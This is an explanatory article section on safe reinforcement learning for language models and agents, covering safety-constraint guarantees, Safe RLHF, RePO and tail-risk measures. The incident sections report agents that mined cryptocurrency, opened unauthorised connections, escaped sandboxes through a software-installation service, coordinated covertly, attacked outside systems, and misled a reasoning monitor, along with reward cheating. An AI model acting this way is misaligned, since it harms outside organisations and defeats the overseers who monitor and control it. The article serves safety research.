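Halving the error multiplies the first term by 256 and the second by 128. Training 80 parameters instead of 8 multiplies the second term by 100,000. These terms are upper bounds, and a better algorithm or proof might lower them considerably. The first term comes from the safety labels, because the barrier divides by the margin, so small errors near the limit have large effects. Even if the agent could observe reward and harm directly, as in a simulator, the number of trajectories would still grow at a leading rate of ε⁻⁶. The rest of the first term comes from having to ask many people about each trajectory.

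People are unlikely to provide this many answers, so another model would probably have to act as the judge, as in the experiment. The guarantee would then cover what that model considers harmful, and the agent would adopt that model's mistakes.

### What does the guarantee leave out?

The theorem guarantees that every policy is feasible with a probability of at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of rounds and δ is the chance of a bad estimate in one round. The language model experiment used T = 300 and δ = 0.1, which gives a meaningless lower bound of 1 − 30 = −29. For a 99% guarantee over 300 rounds, δ would have to be about 0.00003, which requires a larger allowance for error and therefore more judgements or smaller steps. The researchers also measured constants such as M during test runs instead of deriving them from the theory. The method worked in the experiments with these settings,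 but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

Someone also has to supply a policy that already satisfies the safety constraints with some margin. For a language model, this could be a version that has had safety training. For a robot learning a new skill, the only policy known to be safe may be to stand still, and small changes to that policy may not produce useful behavior.

The guarantee also assumes that the formula for human choices is correct. If a trajectory is exactly on the limit, the formula predicts that half of the judges will call it harmless. Suppose the judges are a little lenient and 60% do. The algorithm then estimates a margin of log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4, although the true margin is zero. Asking more people shrinks its allowance for error without correcting the estimate, because the allowance covers only chance variation. The simulated judges in both experiments followed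 the formula exactly. In studies of real people, Knox and colleagues found that it predicted individual answers poorly.

The formula also depends on people disagreeing, since it measures a response's distance from the limit by how divided they are. If all 256 judges agree that a response is harmless, the algorithm gives it the highest possible score, whether it is barely acceptable or completely innocent. A large number of barely acceptable responses could then hide the harm done by a few terrible ones.

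Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only a policy's average. In the language model experiment, a policy that scored 5 for harmlessness on half of its responses and 0 on the other half would average 2.5. This is above the limit of 2.25, so the policy would count as feasible even though half of its responses were as harmful as the scale allows. A stricter limit would reduce the share of such responses, but only a limit that required a perfect average would rule them out. SABRE does rule out individual harmful actions, provided people never give it a wrong label.

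## Do these methods work for language models and software agents?

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, its actions are pieces of text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes only after the last token. The model explores by sampling. If it gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, it writes "no" in about three attempts out of ten, and training makes the better-scoring answer more likely. Most training also penalises the model for moving away from the version it started as:

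training score = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

With β = 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the original model loses about 0.23 from its reward. This penalty keeps exploration close to text the original model might have written.

A chat model that writes dangerous instructions during training does little direct harm, because only graders see them. Most of the harm comes after release. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a chat model causes harm only through a user, while an agent with tools can cause it directly. An agent that runs code, sends emails or edits files can therefore do damage while it trains, as a robot can. A partly trained model can also reach people if someone inspects or deploys it, which is one reason Chen and colleagues tested their training-time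 guarantee on a language model.

### Two questions about every answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's overall preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using a labelling scheme from the earlier *BeaverTails* dataset (2023). If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, people can rate a detailed answer as more helpful than a refusal but also as more harmful.

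Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with the cost of an imagined borderline answer set to zero. Li and colleagues later added their dead zone to a cost model of this kind.

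Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty. For comparison, they tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

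The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote three to six different answers to each prompt and crowdworkers judged them. The researchers trained new reward and cost models on these judgements, then trained the chat model again. The chat model learned to handle most of the original dangerous prompts, so from the second round onwards the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers themselves (red-teaming) and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. In this case people searched for examples of danger, much as ReQueST did by generating imagined drives off the road.

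Crowdworkers rated 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, and still rated 2.45%, or about one in 41, harmful after the third round. The model also became more helpful, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. Many of the test prompts were designed to be risky, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. But the experiment covered only single questions and answers, and a longer conversation gives a user more chances to steer the model towards harm.

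Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of judgements) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

When a safety limit applies to the average cost of a model's answers, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero even though the second answer exceeds it. A model could also offset harmful answers by being needlessly cautious about harmless prompts.

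They demonstrated the problem with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit made it no safer. Their alternative, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), sets every negative cost to zero before averaging:

penalty = λ × average of max(cost, 0)

The two answers in the example now average (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, so the penalty applies. In each batch, RePO trains the safe answers only for helpfulness and the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. Unlike the weight in the Lagrangian method, λ never falls, though it has a ceiling.

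Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model. The table gives the share of answers that each AI judge rated safe:

| Model and judge | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

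With Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's answers had an average cost of −12.5, well within the limit, but the cost model still classified more than 9% of them as unsafe. RePO made both models safer and slightly more helpful than they were at the start, while Safe RLHF made both slightly less helpful.

The cost model's ratings favor RePO, because RePO trained against that model. GPT-4's ratings are more independent, but they mostly cover answers to other prompts, so the two sets of ratings could differ because GPT-4's prompts were harder. No people rated the answers. GPT-4 rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers unsafe, so penalizing each harmful answer makes such answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

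Researchers disagree about whether to go further and limit the cost of every single answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this would make training brittle, because it would depend entirely on the worst possible response. Its method averages the costs and penalises only an average above the limit, so the pair of answers at −10 and 5 would not be penalised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also limits the average, but adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with a chosen probability.

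Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of a new model's costs with that of a reference model. They rank each model's answers from least to most harmful and measure how much the new model improves at each rank. Suppose four equally likely answers from the reference model have costs of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the new model's have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 12. The improvements are 1, 2, 3 and 0, because the basic formula counts an increase in harm as zero, and their average is 1.5. If the required average is 1, the new model passes even though its worst answer is more harmful than the reference model's.

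A designer can fix this by giving the most harmful ranks more weight. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the improvement in the example is zero and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues report that their method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a test unlike the training data, and remained competitive in helpfulness. The same problem affects robots. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes in simulated navigation and movement tasks, and found violations that the overall average did not show.

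### Agents that did harm during training

All of this work on answers concerns text that someone can read before it has any effect, but a software agent's actions take effect immediately. At least two companies have described unwanted actions by agents during reinforcement learning.

*Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. During training, ROME tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers learned of this after a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across several training runs, and training records showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

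The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The matching records are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but they don't show why it learned to behave this way. The team noticed the behavior through the firewall rather than the training curves. If the reward measures only success on the task, it can look normal while the agent does damage elsewhere.

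The second account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In training runs that began in May and June 2026, OpenAI had switched off internet access and communication between agents in many of the environments. Agents got around both restrictions by exploiting a shared service for installing software, where they left each other notes and used its internet connection to send requests. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs and found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training, and that training had reinforced the probing.

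In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, not training. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

Serious harm to outsiders during training may still be rare. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, for cases where a model had reached the internet and done harm. It found four incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all in evaluations, and nothing of similar severity in training. But the search started from signs of internet access, so it could have missed damage inside Anthropic's own network.

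### Sandboxes in place of learned limits

Developers mostly protect the outside world by training agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes should have no external effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats this as non-negotiable for agents that operate websites, because an exploring agent that finds a real delete button might press it ten thousand times overnight. The guide recommends that the agent learn first from recorded behaviour and then by trial and error on a copy of the site or a mock system. The agent then rehearses with commands that have no real effect. Only the finished agent touches the live system, and a person has to confirm risky actions.

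A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't teach the agent that it made one. If deleting a customer's files is the quickest way to finish a task in the sandbox, and nothing marks the deletion as harmful, the agent learns to delete files and may keep doing so after release. Developers still need judgements about harm, although they can collect them after the agent acts instead of before.

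Sandboxes have an advantage over ReQueST's learned simulators because they run real programs, so the agent sees what its commands actually do. But sandboxes can have security gaps. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that their sandbox needed for installing software. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

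Both companies have since added something closer to the blockers of Saunders and colleagues. Anthropic's evaluations now use a classifier to detect escape attempts. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a similar classifier for them, modified so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. Otherwise, the model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker.

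OpenAI requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever those models train with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A software agent can do a great deal in half an hour, so this monitoring can supplement a blocker but can't replace one.

Some researchers have tried to teach agents safety limits directly. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives language-model agents yes-or-no danger warnings in small grid worlds, and the agents use them to work out rules in words. In a task where pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, one agent concluded that certain cells were dangerous to enter from the north. It found a detour that triggered no warnings, and its true score, which accounts for damage, was 43. An agent that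 only reasoned step by step scored 35 and triggered three warnings. With Claude Sonnet as the model, the typical result in each of the five grid worlds was zero warnings.

Agents can also learn from recorded examples of bad actions without trying those actions, but this has been less useful. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on tool actions that a program had labelled as wrong. This worked no better than ordinary training on the correct actions alone, and none of the agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact a user meant. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains agents to explore unfamiliar software more effectively, but leaves permissions, monitoring and human oversight to whoever deploys the agents.

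These three studies are weak evidence that tool-using agents can explore safely. Grid worlds and recorded examples can't show whether an agent could learn on a live system without doing harm, and none of the studies offers the kind of guarantee that Chen and colleagues or SABRE provide.

### Who can judge a run that lasts ten hours?

The methods in earlier sections mostly ask a person about a short clip or a single action, but each run in the four incidents that Anthropic found involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model. Even if a person could judge each transcript in one minute, reviewing 481 million of them would take about 4,000 years of full-time work. Anthropic used a simple scan to reduce the number to 9.2 million and had Claude review those, which would still have taken one person about 77 years at the same pace.

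People can also trust too much in what a model writes about itself. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation, which the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. A longer investigation cast doubt on this explanation. Researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of its run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

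An AI judge made a similar mistake. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. An agent's explanations give a judge useful information about the agent's intentions, but the agent can also use them to mislead the judge.

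Mistakes in checking training tasks can do damage later. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating to find out what such flaws can lead to. It then tested the model in scenarios where another language model invented the results of every command, so no real system was at risk. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training.

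AI judges already make many of the safety judgements in this field, including all those in the language-model experiments by Peng and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* used an AI judge to score whole runs by agents with tools, and found that 84% of the improvement from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. That figure is only as reliable as the judge's safety scores.

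When the answers are short, AI and human judges can agree quite well on which model is better. Dai and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare their final model with the original. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that the final model would win about 80% of comparisons on harmlessness, and GPT-4's ratings imply 82%. The figures for helpfulness were further apart, at 89% from the human ratings and 80% from GPT-4's.

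A judge can agree with others about which model is better and still be unreliable on individual answers. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF classified 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose it made mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless answers, and judged 10,000 answers from the final model, of which 245 were harmful. It would catch about 210 of those and miss 35, but it would also flag about 1,380 harmless answers, so 13% of its warnings would be correct. A person could check the flagged answers, but would spend most of the time on false alarms and would not see the 35 harmful answers the judge missed.
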